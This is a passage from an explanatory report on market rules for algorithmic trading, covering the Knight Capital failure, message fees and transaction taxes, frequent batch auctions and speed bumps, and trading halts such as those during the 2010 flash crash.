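SEBI defines a black box by what the customer knows, so even a simple program counts as one if its provider keeps the logic secret. That suits a rule meant to protect customers, who rely on the provider's judgment much as they would on an analyst's. The definition fits learning systems less well, because a program that revises its strategy after every trade could in principle need a new registration each time, unless the exchange treats the learning method as the logic and ignores what the program has learned.

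### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, shows what can happen when a firm's outside controls exist mostly on paper. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a routine software update that Knight made to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code for its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

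The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. In the days before the launch, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check. When orders with the reused setting reached that server, they started Power Peg.

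Power Peg used to count the shares it traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the router's code without retesting Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5bn of some shares and had sold about $3.15bn of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460m.

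Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, its system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building, but their monitoring tool could not stop orders and fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

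The SEC found that Knight lacked several controls the Market Access Rule required. It had no adequate check for erroneous orders as they left the router, such as a comparison of outgoing orders with incoming ones. Nothing automatically stopped orders that breached its firm-wide capital limits or the $2m limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. Knight had a price cap, but it did not cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders.

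Reading the new code would probably not have prevented the loss, because the code worked correctly on the seven servers that had it. An inspector would have had to compare the software on all eight servers or test a function that Knight believed it had retired. Knight could easily have done both, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the loss. A regulator reading the code afterwards, as the CFTC later proposed to do, could have explained the failure but not stopped it.

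A working position limit would have stopped Knight's unwanted trading without anyone knowing the cause. The unwanted positions came to $6.65bn. At a steady pace, they would have grown by about $2.5m a second, and a $2m limit would have tripped within the first second. That limit may have been too tight for normal business, but at the same pace even a $200m limit would have tripped in under a minute and a half. If losses rose in proportion to the position, Knight would have lost about $14m under the $200m limit.

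The rule requiring such limits had already been in force for months, however. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Outside control therefore still requires inspecting the limits, but not the trading strategy. Inspecting limits is much easier, because an examiner can send a test order that exceeds the limit and see whether the system blocks it.

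### When the damage is larger than the firm

Knight agreed to pay $12m in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the $460m the mistake had already cost the firm. If the risk of losing that much had not made Knight check its servers, the risk of losing slightly more would probably not have done so either.

Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, argues that the problem goes beyond one careless firm. Trading programs have to act on guesses about future markets, so some errors are unavoidable. Errors spread because programs on other exchanges react to the resulting prices within fractions of a second, and many of those programs work in similar ways. A small firm can therefore cause more damage than it could pay for.

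Yadav finds that each of the usual legal standards then fails. Rules against fraud require proof of intent, so they excuse honest mistakes, however large. Negligence rules excuse reasonable risks, which can also end in disaster. Strict liability, under which even a careful firm pays for the harm it causes, runs into the judgment-proof problem that Shavell described. It may even encourage recklessness. If a small error in a cautious strategy could bankrupt a firm, the firm may see little reason not to choose a riskier and more profitable one.

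Yadav adds that the harm is hard to estimate beforehand. A toy maker may know from experience that 5% of its toys are defective and can set money aside, but a trading firm has no comparable figure for the damage its program could do once thousands of others react to it.

The Knight case supports only part of Yadav's argument. Knight's failure disturbed the wider market. The SEC found that prices in 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. But some other traders got better prices as a result while others got worse ones, and Knight itself bore the $460m loss. A second technician could also have caught the mistake, so it was not an unavoidable error of prediction. Full support for Yadav would require a case in which a firm took reasonable care and still left others with losses that it could not pay.

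Yadav proposes making exchanges help cover the losses when a trader cannot pay. Exchanges see the orders first and can disconnect a faulty program, but they also earn fees from the firms they are supposed to discipline. Sharing the losses would give them a reason to act sooner. The CFTC's principles require exchanges to prevent disruptions but do not make them share the losses.

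## Can fees and taxes change what fast traders do?

An exchange can charge trading firms for the orders they send without knowing how their programs work. Economists call such a charge a corrective tax when it is meant to make people pay for the harm they do to others. *Throttling hyperactive robots* (Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, 2018) compares it to a tax on road congestion, which is mainly meant to move drivers out of the rush hour, not to raise money. In a stock market, the traffic consists of messages to enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange has to buy computers to handle them, and other traders have to process the data.

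Suppose each message costs other traders a total of one cent. If the exchange charges one cent per message, a market maker who would lose five cents by leaving an old price in place will still send the update, but a program that gains a tenth of a cent from each message will stop sending them. The exchange has to know roughly how much harm a message does, but not what it is worth to the sender. An equal cap on everyone's messages might block the useful update too.

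### Charging for orders that don't trade

In practice exchanges rarely know the harm, so several have charged only for messages above a threshold. The usual measure is the order-to-trade ratio (OTR), the number of messages a trader sends divided by the number of trades it makes. For a trader with N messages and T trades, a threshold of k and a charge of f for each message above it, the bill is

fee = f × max(0, N − k · T)

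The Oslo Stock Exchange introduced such a fee in September 2012. It set k at 70 and f at 0.05 Norwegian kroner (NOK), a little under one US cent at the time, and calculated the ratio monthly. Three invented traders would pay the following if every message counted:

| Trader | Messages | Trades | Ratio | Fee (NOK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker in a busy share | 60,000 | 1,000 | 60:1 | 0 |
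| Market maker in a quiet share | 20,000 | 50 | 400:1 | 825 |
| Trader flooding the exchange | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000:1 | 49,650 |

The trader flooding the exchange pays by far the most, but the market maker in the quiet share also pays, because it has to keep its prices up to date while it waits for customers. Oslo therefore left orders that stayed unchanged for more than a second out of the ratio, along with changes that improved an order's price or size. If 17,000 of this market maker's messages were left out, its ratio would fall to 60:1 and it would pay nothing. Oslo also ignored trades worth less than NOK 500, so a trader could not lower its ratio by making many tiny trades.

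### Canada's uncertain bill

Canada's market regulator, IIROC, recovers the cost of monitoring trading from brokers and exchanges. It charged according to trading volume until April 2012, when it began to charge for messages as well. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, compared trading on the Toronto Stock Exchange in March and April. In their data, 94 of the 3,516 trader identities sent about four-fifths of all messages. After the change, messages fell by about 30% and bid-ask spreads rose by 9%.

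Most of the heavy senders behaved like market makers, doing 74% of their trading through standing offers that others accepted. Making price updates more expensive was therefore likely to widen spreads. IIROC exempted registered market makers from parts of the new charges, but not the high-frequency firms that did the same job informally.

The 2013 version of the study found that institutions paid wider spreads, while small investors who traded immediately saw no significant change. A later version, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that market-wide spreads rose 13% and that small investors also paid 9% more. A broader measure of trading costs rose almost 29% for institutions that traded immediately.

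Very large investors gained, however. *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (Korajczyk and Murphy, 2018) examined about 1.2 million institutional trades. After the fee change, the part of the cost that doesn't depend on a trade's size rose by about 0.03% of the trade's value. But price impact, the amount by which a large order pushes the price against the investor placing it, fell by about 15%. The two effects cancelled out for trades of around $2m, so a fund buying $500,000 of shares typically paid more and one buying $10m paid less. Korajczyk and Murphy argue that fast traders detect a large order while it is still under way and reprice or trade alongside it, and that the fee made this more expensive. Investors with a record of profitable trades benefited most. The Canadian fee therefore changed what fast traders did, but it also shifted costs from large, well-informed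 investors to smaller ones.

The size of the response is puzzling because the fee turned out to be tiny. At the April rate of about $0.00022 per message, an average heavy sender with 250,000 messages a day would have owed only $55 a day. Malinova and colleagues point out that traders could not know the fee in advance, since each firm's bill depended on how many messages everyone else sent. They estimate that IIROC's charge per trade also rose, from about 2.2 cents to 5.5 cents. For a firm that sent 50 messages per trade, that increase cost three times as much as the message fee. The Canadian case is therefore good evidence that a change in charges can alter trading, but we can't infer much from it about how traders would respond to a known price per message.

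The study also had no comparison group of unaffected shares and relied on a measure of US volatility to adjust for market conditions. Malinova and colleagues report that other researchers found a similar rise in spreads on a smaller Canadian exchange over 19 months, which makes it less likely that the rise was a one-month coincidence.

### Milan and Oslo

The Milan stock exchange introduced its own fee on 2 April 2012, reportedly at the request of the Italian regulator, CONSOB. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) describes charges of one euro cent per order above a daily ratio of 100 orders per trade, two cents above 500 and 2.5 cents above 1,000, with a cap of €1,000 per firm per day. If each rate applied only to the orders in its band, a firm with 100 trades would reach the cap at 80,000 orders and pay nothing for any further orders that day.

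Despite the cap, the average ratio, which had been between 30:1 and 200:1, fell to 10:1 or less, and the fee raised almost no money. Only seven firms had been averaging more than 100:1. Friederich and Payne suspect that these firms worried less about paying the fee than about what CONSOB would do if they ignored it. If so, the same fee might have much less effect without a regulator backing it.

To measure the effect on other investors, Friederich and Payne matched 51 Italian shares with 51 similar ones from five other eurozone countries and compared the two months before the fee with the two months after. Spreads in Italy rose no more than elsewhere. But depth, the quantity on offer at given prices, fell by 20% at the best prices and by 30% across the best five. A run of ten trades moved prices about 45% further than before.

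CONSOB had worried that much of the visible depth was misleading, because fast traders could cancel their orders before anyone traded with them. Losing only orders of that kind would not have affected other investors, so the larger price movements suggest that many of the lost orders were genuine. Milan's share of trading in these companies slipped from 81.7% to 78.7%, but depth also fell when Friederich and Payne added up the offers on all the competing exchanges, so the missing orders had not simply moved elsewhere.

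However, Capelle-Blancard (2017), in *Curbing the growth of stock trading?*, used German companies and smaller Italian ones for comparison and found that the Milan fee had no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility. The studies may disagree partly because they used different comparison shares, so the Italian losses are less certain than the fall in the ratio.

In Oslo, Jørgensen and colleagues compared shares with high and low ratios and found no significant harm to spreads, depth or volatility. They also found that trading did not noticeably shift to rival exchanges. They credit the exemptions, which let market makers keep offering prices without accumulating fees. They contrast this with a 15% rise in Italian spreads, although Friederich and Payne's published results show that spreads also rose in the comparison countries.

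It is less clear whether the Oslo fee changed traders' behaviour. Where a trader's ratio in a share was above 50:1 in May 2012, it had fallen by an average of 36% by September, and where it was below 50:1, it had risen by 54%. But unusually high ratios tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise even without a fee, and the first group contained only 64 cases. When Jørgensen and colleagues compared ratios for whole shares rather than for individual traders, the fall among the busiest shares was not statistically significant. The lack of harm may therefore be partly due to the threshold affecting few traders.

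### What the ratio misses

Even a well-designed ratio is only a proxy for harm. Friederich and Payne cite research finding that market making accounted for more than 80% of high-frequency traders' orders on Nasdaq's Nordic exchanges. A fee on messages will therefore fall mainly on market makers unless it exempts them. But a spoofer who enters and cancels ten large false orders for every real trade sends only 21 messages per trade, far below Oslo's threshold of 70.

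The US exchange Direct Edge ran into the first of these problems. In June 2012 it began to penalize firms with a monthly ratio above 100:1, and withdrew the scheme about three months later. It told the SEC that the penalty may have discouraged traders from posting offers at several prices in less active shares, the opposite of what it wanted. The EU nevertheless required trading venues to have systems that limit the ratio under MiFID II.

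Exempting market makers fixes part of this, but someone then has to decide which orders are useful. Oslo used a rule about time and price, which a computer can apply to every order without examining the program that sent it. A trader can still get around the rule by waiting slightly more than a second before cancelling. A message fee also doesn't remove the reward for being first. Speed bumps, which deliberately delay orders, try to address that problem more directly.

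### Taxes on trades

A transaction tax applies to trades, so it does not directly penalize a program that sends thousands of orders and cancels nearly all of them. France introduced one in August 2012, together with a separate tax on high-frequency trading. *Sand in the Chips?* (Colliard and Hoffmann, 2014) examined how high-frequency market makers and institutions responded. Colliard and Hoffmann later concluded that the transaction tax had reduced trading volume and liquidity, and had not improved the market by changing who traded. *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience* (Jacob Leal and Napoletano, 2016) cites an early version of their work as evidence that a transaction tax can lead to fewer rapid cancellations.

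Italy followed in 2013 with a transaction tax and a tax aimed at fast traders who quickly cancel or change their orders. Capelle-Blancard found that the Italian taxes had no meaningful effect on liquidity or volatility, but that trading outside exchanges dropped substantially. Because the two taxes came close together, it is hard to separate the effect of the tax on fast traders.

According to a proposal for a US transaction tax published by Brookings (2020), a small tax would reduce some rapid trading strategies, but there was no strong evidence that it would make markets less risky or bubbles less likely.

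### Testing the rules in a simulated market

Real exchanges seldom try several rules under the same conditions, so Jacob Leal and Napoletano built an artificial market to compare the rules. Its slow traders act at set intervals and either follow recent price trends or bet that the price will return to the share's underlying value. Each fast trader acts when the price has just moved by more than that trader's own threshold. Fast traders see the slow traders' orders before placing their own, and cancel their orders if they expect a loss.

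The market produces flash crashes, which Jacob Leal and Napoletano define as falls of at least 5% that reverse within 30 minutes. They ran each version 50 times for 1,200 simulated minutes, with the following average results:

| Rule | Volatility | Flash crashes | Length of a crash (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.016 | 4.6 | 7.1 |
| 1% fee on cancelled orders | 0.007 | 2.1 | 12.1 |
| Orders must stay for 5 minutes | 0.005 | 1.1 | 13.9 |
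| 1% tax on fast traders' trades | 0.009 | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| Halt after a 5% price move | 0.010 | Unchanged by design | 13.3 |
| Halt before a 5% price move | 0.005 | None by design | – |

The fee, the tax and the minimum resting time all made the market calmer, but the crashes that remained lasted longer. In the model, fast traders start crashes by selling aggressively into a thin market, and also end them by placing new orders at better prices. When cancelling is expensive or forbidden, orders from the worst moment of the crash stay in the book and hold the price down.

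The transaction tax calmed the market less than a cancellation fee of the same size because it encourages fast traders to cancel orders, while the fee discourages them. On a $10,000 order, a 1% charge is $100. A fast trader facing the fee keeps the order unless it expects to lose more than $100, but one facing the tax cancels unless it expects to gain at least $100. Only taxes of 10% or more calmed the market as much as the fee did, largely by driving fast traders out.

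The crash counts probably overstate the benefit of rules that slow recovery. A fall that takes 31 minutes to reverse does not count as a flash crash, so a rule can reduce the count by making crashes last longer. When orders had to stay for 20 minutes, the remaining crashes lasted 26 minutes on average, and when orders had to stay for 40 minutes, no crashes were counted. But volatility also fell sharply, so the definition does not explain all of the improvement.

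A bigger limitation is that the model's fast traders bet on short-term price movements, but the firms that Canada's fee affected most were largely market makers. The 1% cancellation fee narrowed the average spread by about a third in the simulation. The spread widened in Canada, where market makers had to recover the cost of stale prices from their customers.

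## Can a different matching rule end the race for speed?

Unlike a message fee, a different matching rule could remove the reward for being first, so the exchange would not have to detect racers, fine them or understand their programs. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed such a rule, the frequent batch auction, which matches orders in groups instead of one at a time. Evidence from London and Taiwan supports much of their diagnosis. But few stock exchanges have adopted the rule, and the largest earn a lot from selling speed.

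### One market maker against four rivals

An ordinary order book processes messages one at a time. After public news, the market maker tries to cancel its old offer while rivals try to trade against it first, which traders call sniping. If N equally fast firms, including the market maker, see the news at the same moment, chance decides whose message the exchange processes first. Only one of the N messages is the cancellation, so the market maker is sniped with probability (N − 1)/N, or four times in five when there are five firms.

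Economists call the snipers' profit latency arbitrage. It comes from acting faster on information that everyone in the race has, whereas a trader who has discovered something about a company profits from knowing more than others.

In the earlier order book example, the market maker stood to lose $8 on its $10.02 offer when the share's value rose to $10.10. Against four equally fast rivals, its expected loss is 4/5 × $8 = $6.40. Suppose four investors each trade 100 shares between one such jump and the next. Each pays half of the four-cent spread, or $2, so the market maker takes in $8 and keeps $1.60 on average. Each sniper wins one race in five, so it also averages 1/5 × $8 = $1.60.

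At a spread of four cents, firms are therefore equally willing to quote prices and to snipe. At three cents, the market maker would take in $6 and expect to lose $6.80, so it would do better to stop quoting and snipe at others. Competition between market makers therefore can't push the spread below four cents.

Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, use a more general version of this condition:

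λ(investors) · s/2 = [λ(public) + λ(private)] · L(s)

Here s is the spread, each λ is the rate at which investors, public news or private information arrives, and L(s) is the market maker's average loss if its old offer is still there when the value changes. The number of firms, N, drops out of the equation because a firm that posts quotes bears (N − 1)/N of the loss from public news and gives up the 1/N of the prize it could have expected as a sniper. Ending latency arbitrage would remove the public term and narrow the spread. The private term would remain, because a market maker can still lose to someone who knows more.

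A firm that became slightly faster than the rest would win every race, so each firm has a reason to buy microwave links or rent space closer to the exchange. When its rivals do the same, no firm has an advantage and all have spent more. In the 2015 model, firms end up spending the entire prize on speed.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

These races are hard to see in ordinary market data because failed attempts to trade or cancel leave no mark on the order book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the London Stock Exchange's complete message records, which the UK regulator had obtained under its legal powers. The records covered 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contained roughly 2.2 billion messages about the shares of 350 large companies.

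They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers in the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The second message also had to follow the first too quickly to be a response to it. The maximum gap allowed between the two messages varied with the exchange's processing time but never exceeded 500 microseconds.

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Across all shares, the winner most often beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange after the losing one because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. For a typical large company, races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume.

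The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races lost money measured against the price one second later. Together, however, the profits came to 0.53 basis points (0.0053%) of the value traded outside races, or £53 for every £1m. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that a market design without latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They estimate that races in share trading are worth around $5bn a year worldwide (range $2.3bn to $8.4bn), though this extrapolates from nine weeks of data from one exchange.

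Unlike those in the simple model, most market makers in London did not compete on equal terms. Six firms won 82% of the races, and only about one race in ten went to someone cancelling an offer. The average race contained about three attempts to trade and 0.4 attempts to cancel, which suggests that many firms with offers in the book were too slow even to try cancelling. The theory allows for this, since a slow market maker in the example above would lose the full $8 at every jump but still break even at the same four-cent spread.

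### Turning the race into an auction

Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested holding an auction every tenth of a second, for example. Each auction would work as follows.

1. The exchange collects new orders and cancellations during the interval without matching any of them.
2. At the end, it adds up how many shares buyers want at each price and how many sellers are offering.
3. If supply and demand meet, the exchange sets a single price and everyone who trades pays or receives it.
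4. The exchange publishes the result and the orders that remain, and the next interval begins.

This protects the market maker mainly by giving it time to cancel. If a sniper can react 100 microseconds sooner than the market maker, the head start matters only when news arrives in a particular 100-microsecond window near the end of the interval. The interval lasts a tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds, so news arriving at random would fall in that window one time in a thousand.

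Even if the market maker misses the deadline, the snipers have to compete on price instead of speed, because being first gives none of them priority. In the example, they all know that the share is worth $10.10. A sniper who bids $10.05 loses to one who bids $10.06, and the bidding continues until the price reaches about $10.10. The market maker's old offer at $10.02 still sells, but at the auction price, so the market maker loses nothing. This protection depends on having several snipers, since a lone sniper could still buy at $10.02.

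Firms can't easily evade this rule by disguising what their programs do, because the exchange treats every order in the batch alike. The exchange also doesn't need to know which firms are racing. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching would also increase market depth and so make small flash crashes less likely.

### Delaying the snipers

Speed bumps change less of the exchange's design. IEX, a US exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Delaying every message equally would not change the order of arrival, so it would not by itself help a market maker win a race to cancel. The delay does help traders who ask IEX to keep their prices in line with the wider market, because IEX can update those prices while a sniper's order is still waiting. Budish, Lee and Shim therefore class IEX's design among those that address only part of the problem.

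An asymmetric speed bump, which exchanges have tried in Canada, delays orders that would trade against a standing offer but lets cancellations through immediately. The market maker then wins any race in which it is behind by less than the delay. Nine out of ten London races had a margin of about 200 microseconds or less, so a short delay could reverse many of the races in which the market maker was trying to cancel. But a market maker could also use the delay to withdraw an offer while an ordinary investor's order was waiting.

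### Taiwan's experiment in reverse

The Taiwan Stock Exchange (TWSE) was the only large stock market that relied mainly on batch auctions, which it held every five seconds, until it switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. If the theory is right, market makers should have lost more to faster or better-informed traders after the switch.

*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compares the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar South Korean ones. Taiwan's switch to continuous trading coincided with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which affected the two markets in similar ways. As a further precaution, the main comparison leaves out February, March and April 2020.

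The cost of trading immediately has two parts. Price impact is how far the price moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade, so it measures those losses. The realized spread is the rest, which covers the market maker's other costs and its profit. The first two columns of figures below are simple averages in basis points, and the last adjusts for changes in Korea and in trading conditions.

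| | Before | After | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price impact | 4.7 | 8.4 | +36.4% |
| Realized spread | 17.7 | 15.1 | −10.9% |
| Total cost | 22.4 | 23.5 | +5.1% |

The rise in price impact fits the London evidence reasonably well. Aquilina and colleagues attributed 31% of price impact to races, so adding races on that scale to a market without them would raise price impact by about 45%.

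The rise in total cost is less certain. The adjusted changes, applied to the starting levels, amount to a 1.7 basis point increase in price impact and a 1.9 basis point decrease in the realized spread, which would almost cancel out. The 5.1% rise comes from a separate estimate of total cost. Indriawan and colleagues also found no net change in cost for the less heavily traded shares in their sample, and mixed effects on how efficiently prices reflected information.

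Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reports that spreads fell and depth more than doubled after the same switch, whereas Indriawan and colleagues found wider spreads and slightly less depth. Citadel Securities is a large market maker with an interest in continuous trading, but spreads and depth are also hard to compare across the two systems. A batch auction has no continuously available quotes, so Indriawan and colleagues used the orders left unfilled after each auction as a substitute, and another choice could give different results.

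Taiwan's old system also held auctions five seconds apart, 50 times the tenth of a second that Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market improved when the exchange shortened the interval from 25 seconds to five between 2010 and 2014. Traders may therefore benefit from more frequent auctions even if they lose when the auctions stop.

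When the exchange switched to continuous trading in 2020, it also introduced new types of order, according to TWSE's *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024). These included "immediate or cancel" orders, which trade at once or are cancelled. Snipers in London used such orders for more than 90% of their attempts. The Taiwanese results therefore reflect both continuous trading and new order types that help traders exploit it.

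### What batch auctions might cost

*Discrete or continuous trading?* (Haas and Zoican, 2016) finds that batching can worsen liquidity unless the auctions are particularly frequent or particularly rare. In its model, a market maker's offer can still become stale if the auction closes before the market maker has processed the latest news. Fast traders also offer more shares than they would in a continuous market, which gives snipers more to take. Competition between snipers has the opposite effect and narrows the spread.

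A later model, *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (2020), examines the problem of the lone sniper, a fast trader who has nobody to bid against because no other fast trader arrived in time for the auction. This is more likely when an exchange holds auctions more often. Faster trading and longer intervals between auctions then help other investors by bringing more snipers into each auction. In the model, fast traders still earn less from their information under batch auctions than under continuous trading.

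*Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* confirms that batching is more efficient when all news is public. But it also finds that when some investors know more than others, market makers in a batch auction can charge more than their costs, even under perfect competition. The paper proposes a small change to the auction to fix this, so its finding is more an argument for designing the auction carefully than for keeping continuous trading.

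*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (Aldridge, 2026) favours a third design, the dark pool, where traders can't see one another's orders. In Aldridge's model, a visible order book encourages traders to waste effort timing their orders to improve their place in the queue. Dark pools do better overall than both continuous trading and batch auctions when orders arrive at a moderate rate and losses to better-informed traders are limited.

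Field evidence on these costs is thin. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* links periodic auctions to smaller losses for market makers, as the theory predicts. But the auctions made up for only part of the liquidity that separate trading restrictions had removed. *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks* (Jagannathan, 2019) used data from India's National Stock Exchange and found that matching the same orders in auctions one second apart gave nearly the same trades and prices as continuous trading. Auctions a minute apart made price crashes significantly less severe. The exercise held the orders fixed, though, and traders would probably send different orders under a different rule. Jagannathan called for market experiments to find out why batch auctions had not been widely adopted.

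### Exchanges that sell speed

Budish, Lee and Shim offer an explanation based on how exchanges make money. In 2015 the average US exchange fee was about $0.0001 a share for each side of a trade, or one cent for 100 shares. Fees are low because US rules let every share trade on every exchange and make it easy to trade wherever the price is best. Speed is more profitable because only Nasdaq can sell space next to Nasdaq's computers. The three main exchange groups earned between $675m and $790m from fast data feeds and space next to their computers in 2015, several times what they earned from trading fees. Budish and colleagues estimate that this revenue had grown to between $1.3bn and $1.5bn by 2022.

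In their model, the first exchange to adopt batch auctions would take business from all the others, and could charge for removing the cost of sniping. But rivals could copy the design. Once two exchanges had it, competition would push trading fees back down, and no exchange could earn anything from speed. Exchanges therefore do best as a group if none of them adopts batch auctions, although each could profit for a while by adopting them first.

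Suppose a large exchange earns $10m a year from selling speed and could make $30m by adopting batch auctions before rivals copied it a year later. At a 5% interest rate, $10m a year forever is worth $200m today, so the exchange keeps its matching rule. A small exchange that earns only $1m a year from speed would give up $20m to gain $30m, so it should switch.

The attempts so far have mostly come from small exchanges and new entrants, as the model predicts. In 2017 the Chicago Stock Exchange, which had a tiny share of US trading, proposed an asymmetric speed bump that would have fully addressed latency arbitrage. Larger exchanges opposed it. The New York Stock Exchange's parent group then bought the Chicago exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018. In March 2021 Cboe, another large exchange group, announced that the SEC had approved batch auctions on BYX, one of Cboe's smaller exchanges,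 but Cboe planned to run them alongside continuous trading.

Exchanges may also prefer continuous trading because they earn more when volume is higher. In Taiwan, volume rose after the switch to continuous trading, probably because sniping itself generates trades.

Investors bear the cost of the race for speed, so in principle they could set up their own exchange. But each loses only about half a basis point, and starting an exchange is expensive. IEX raised more than $100m before the SEC approved it in 2016.

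Regulators can impose batch auctions, but in 2014 Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, said she was wary of prescribing an optimal trading speed. She was open to exchanges introducing the auctions themselves. Budish, Lee and Shim argue that most exchanges have no incentive to do so. They suggest a smaller intervention, such as protecting the first exchange to adopt the design from imitators for one or two years, or making approval cheaper and more predictable. Its success would depend on traders moving to the new auction as readily as they do in the model. A mandate would avoid that uncertainty, but would commit the whole market to a design that no large exchange has tried at the proposed speed. In either case a regulator would have to act first, because most exchanges that could install the auction would lose money by doing so.

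## Do trading halts stop a crash?

Regulators have been wary of imposing batch auctions, but nearly every large stock market has a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price move. An exchange can apply it without knowing why prices are moving. Halts seem to help when a market has briefly run out of buyers. They have helped much less when prices fell after bad news, and a badly designed halt can make a fall worse.

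### Five seconds in May 2010

The best evidence for halts comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account that the CFTC and the SEC published that autumn. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already unsettled, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, were worth about $4.1bn.

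Its program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 20,000 contracts traded in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If panic then doubled the volume, it would try to sell 3,600.

Fast traders and other intermediaries bought at first. Arbitrageurs also bought futures and sold shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of its depth at the start of the day.

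The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. They do this when a chain of stop orders, which turn into sales once the price falls to a chosen level, would push the price too far because there are too few buy orders to absorb the sales. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange reopened with an auction. Prices steadied, and the futures soon began to recover.

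Individual shares had no common pause, and some kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts on both sides. They classified 16 very active accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions as high-frequency traders. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the fund's sale. Shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000, and prices fell significantly further. But the relationship between their trading and price movements was the same as on the three previous days. Someone who had studied these traders all week could have predicted their behaviour on Thursday fairly well and still have missed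 the crash, because the danger came from the size of the sale relative to what all the intermediaries were willing to hold.

The official explanation took almost five months and remains disputed. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never sent orders that would trade immediately. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders did trade immediately, and suggested that the usual link between the futures and a separate fund holding the same shares had broken down. Another group found signs of abnormal trading in the hours before the crash. The pause worked the same way whichever explanation is right. But this is only one case, and nobody knows how far the futures would have fallen without the pause.

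### Limits for the market and for single shares

The US had introduced a market-wide breaker in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, but the flash crash did not trip it. Regulators later changed the thresholds, and *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes the version in force since April 2013. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, stops for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day if it reaches 20%.

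The exchanges also added price bands for single shares, known as limit up-limit down (LULD), which the SEC approved as a pilot in 2012. For most large companies, the bands lie 5% above and below the average price over the past five minutes, and for most smaller ones, 10%. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), by the exchanges' joint committee, gives the example of a large company's share at $25.00, which can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell drops to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy or cancel it. If they don't, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

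In 2025 prices reached this 15-second stage 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed, so about nine in ten cases resolved without one. The committee saw no need to change the bands, although pauses had risen by 22.5% in a year.

The bands move with the price, so sudden jumps trigger a pause but slow slides don't. A share that fell steadily by 1% a minute would stay roughly 3% below its recent average, so it could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause.

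### Why prices may rush towards a halt

As prices fall toward the level that triggers a trading halt, investors may rush to sell before the halt locks them in, pushing prices down to that level. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the effect occurs without panic or faulty programs.

In the model, investors disagree about the future, and the optimists borrow to hold more shares. While the market is open, they can sell some of those shares to reduce their debts whenever prices fall. They can't do this during a halt, when bad news could leave them owing more than their shares are worth. So as a halt approaches, they sell shares to pay off their loans, and the pessimists will buy those shares only at a lower price.

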